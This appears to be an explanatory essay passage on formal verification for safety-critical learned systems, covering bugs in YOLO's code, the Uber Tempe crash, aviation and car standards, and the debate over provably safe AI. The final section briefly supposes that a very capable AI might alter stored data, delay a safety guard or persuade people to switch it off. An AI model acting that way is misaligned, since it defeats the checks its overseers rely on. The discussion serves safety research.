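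Khlaaf and Ryan are more optimistic about the ordinary code around a network. They ran Polyspace, a commercial bug finder, on the C and C++ code of YOLO, a program that recognises objects in images. Polyspace reported many places where the code released memory without checking that this was valid, which could cause the network to load wrong but plausible weights. In a webcam demonstration, two parts of the program could use the same image at once. If this corrupted the image during classification, the network could miss objects or detect ones that weren't there. Requirements against such errors can be written as formulas, but they found almost no tools like Polyspace for Python, the language of many machine-learning libraries.

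Even a requirement about physical distance can be hard to state correctly. No controller can guarantee "the vehicle is never in a collision", because another driver can hit the vehicle while it is parked. One alternative, "the vehicle is never moving when it touches something", is achievable in principle, but it permits the vehicle to stop suddenly in front of a lorry.

### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes faults that show how much of such an accident a proof could have addressed.

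The vehicle's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Nobody can write a complete formula for this kind of error.

Each time the label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It is easy to write a rule that a new label must not remove an object's recorded movement from the prediction. If someone had thought to write that rule, a Horn-clause solver could in principle have found a run that breaks it. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and a solver can't detect that a requirement is missing.

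When the software finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking by one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent manoeuvres. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that second. A closed-loop proof would have had to include those 18 metres in the stopping distance, which might have drawn attention to the danger. A proof that the code matched its design would have succeeded, because the delay was part of the design.

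The vehicle didn't strictly need to recognise a pedestrian. It could have followed a rule that it must always be able to stop short of any detected object ahead. Like the guard in the braking program, this rule doesn't require the object to be labelled. But sensors also detect steam and plastic bags, so a vehicle that followed the rule would sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind might hit it.

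The Board gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber relied on its operators to step in when the software failed. Whether they would do so has nothing to do with the code, so the evidence had to come from studying how people behave during long, uneventful drives.

### What standards and regulators accept

Aviation has the clearest rules for using proofs as evidence. Its software standard, DO-178C, has a supplement on formal methods called DO-333, and a catalogue entry for RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011) lists the original edition as still current. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, explain that it allows proofs to replace some tests. DO-333 defines a formal method broadly, as a mathematically precise description combined with a formal analysis, so Horn-clause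 verification could qualify if it meets the conditions:

- The analysis must be sound. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* quotes the rule that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". For 32-bit code, the proof therefore has to account for overflow.
- Engineers must know, understand and justify every assumption, such as the range of values from a sensor.
- If the proof is about source code, they must show that the property still holds in the binary.
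- They must check that the requirements are complete, partly by hand, because no formal method can detect every missing requirement.
- They must look for code that serves no requirement, using reviews or other analysis that isn't formal.

Airbus used proofs in place of some unit tests on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military aircraft. Engineers wrote a contract for each C function, and a tool tried to prove that the code met it. Airbus still tested how the functions worked together, their timing and their interaction with the hardware. Dassault tried proofs experimentally on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. It had a few hundred conditions to prove, mostly about the ranges of values. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers handled the rest. Moy and Ledinot report that proofs saved both companies money, mainly because repeating a proof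 after a change costs little. Some of their co-authors worked for the two companies, but the savings were on production software or something close to it.

These examples involve ordinary code. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies*, the supplement greatly improved the prospects for using proofs as certification evidence, but people expected to need further guidance to use it. Learned components need even more guidance, because their requirements are harder to state.

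ISO 26262 is the main standard for electronic systems in cars. ISO (2018) lists the second edition of Part 6, on software, as current after a review in 2024. Part 6 recommends, but doesn't require, formal verification at the two highest of the standard's four risk levels. A revision is under way, and ISO (2026) put a draft of Part 8, which includes confidence in software tools, to a 12-week ballot in October. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctions, which don't include a camera network missing a pedestrian while running exactly as built.

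The newer ISO/PAS 8800 addresses that gap. According to ISO (2024), its scope includes harm caused by inadequate outputs from an AI component, as well as by errors and hardware faults. Its table of contents lists sections on safety arguments, categories of evidence and repeated re-evaluation of the argument after release. But it contains no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, such as a verifier in which a language model guesses invariants.

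The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has suggested a sensible test for whether such tools need formal approval. EASA (2026) told Asia-Pacific regulators in September that a tool may not need approval if its users fully and independently verify its outputs, but that it does if a safety activity relies on unverified outputs. By that reasoning, a language model that proposes invariants might not need approval, because an SMT solver checks every proposal. The case for approving the SMT solver, or for checking its proofs, would be much stronger.

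In a 2023 project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA also applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how long mechanical bearings will last. The project concluded that these methods can help show that a network is robust and behaves as intended, but that the tools need further development to handle larger networks.

EASA's rules for AI in aviation are still unfinished. Its first proposal, written in response to the EU's AI Act, sets general standards for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments and that a second proposal would cover individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published draft guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. ED-324, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is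 also a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The UN rules for driverless vehicles take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 | Proofs about aircraft software | Current since 2011 |
| ISO 26262, Part 6 | Road-vehicle software | 2018 edition current |
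| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024; due for revision |
| UN rules on automated driving | Driverless vehicles | Adopted; not yet in effect |
| EASA's first AI proposal | AI in aviation | Awaiting responses to comments |
| ED-324 | Machine learning in aircraft | Draft |

### Clauses as certification evidence

Beyene and Sahu propose using clauses to verify a network and also submitting the clauses themselves as evidence for certification. They consider efficient verification and finding suitable evidence the two main challenges in assuring learned components. Clauses have an exact meaning, and a certifier could run them through a different solver instead of trusting the manufacturer's.

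The proposal works better for a guard than for a network. A reviewer can read the three clauses of the braking program in a few minutes and ask whether the actual brakes lower the speed by 1 per pass. The largest set of rules in Beyene and Sahu's driving experiment contains about 254,000 conditions, which nobody could review by hand. The certifier would also need evidence that the rules match the network. A more useful submission might contain the clauses for the ordinary code, the solver's model, the result of an independent check, and the assumptions with evidence for each.

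### The dispute over provably safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to play a much larger role. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only dependable way to control AI that is more capable than people, because no intelligence can do what is mathematically impossible. They expect that AI systems will find the proofs and simple programs will check them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a safety guarantee needs a mathematical description of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of harm.

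The braking proof is a tiny example of their scheme. The description of the world is the distance equation and the limit on braking, the specification is d ≥ 0, and the verifier is a CHC solver with an independent check.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, so it guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe it accurately. He expects such descriptions to remain rough approximations for most of the dangers people worry about.

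Horn-clause verification gives Tegmark and Omohundro some support. The braking proof covers every planner that acts only by proposing a speed, even one that is cleverer than its designers and is optimizing for a crash. Language models already find invariants that much simpler programs can check. But the proof assumes that nothing alters the stored distance, delays the guard or persuades someone to switch it off. That is reasonable for a small network that only outputs a number, but a very capable system might try to do any of these things.

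Dalrymple and colleagues can reply to the critics that a description doesn't have to be exact. "The brakes lower the speed by at least 1" is also true of every better brake, so it can hold even when we know little about the vehicle. But the critics are right that nobody can prove even this statement about a real brake on a real road. If the tests only show that the brakes fall short in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergency stops, the proof can't justify a lower failure rate in the safety case, however carefully someone has checked it.

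Engineers accept this kind of limit for bridges and aircraft, where they can measure loads and add a margin. A sensor can likewise estimate a vehicle's distance to an obstacle. The objection is more serious when there is nothing comparable to measure. To write a requirement such as "the system's advice never leads anyone to cause serious harm" as clauses, someone would first have to define serious harm and describe how people respond to advice.
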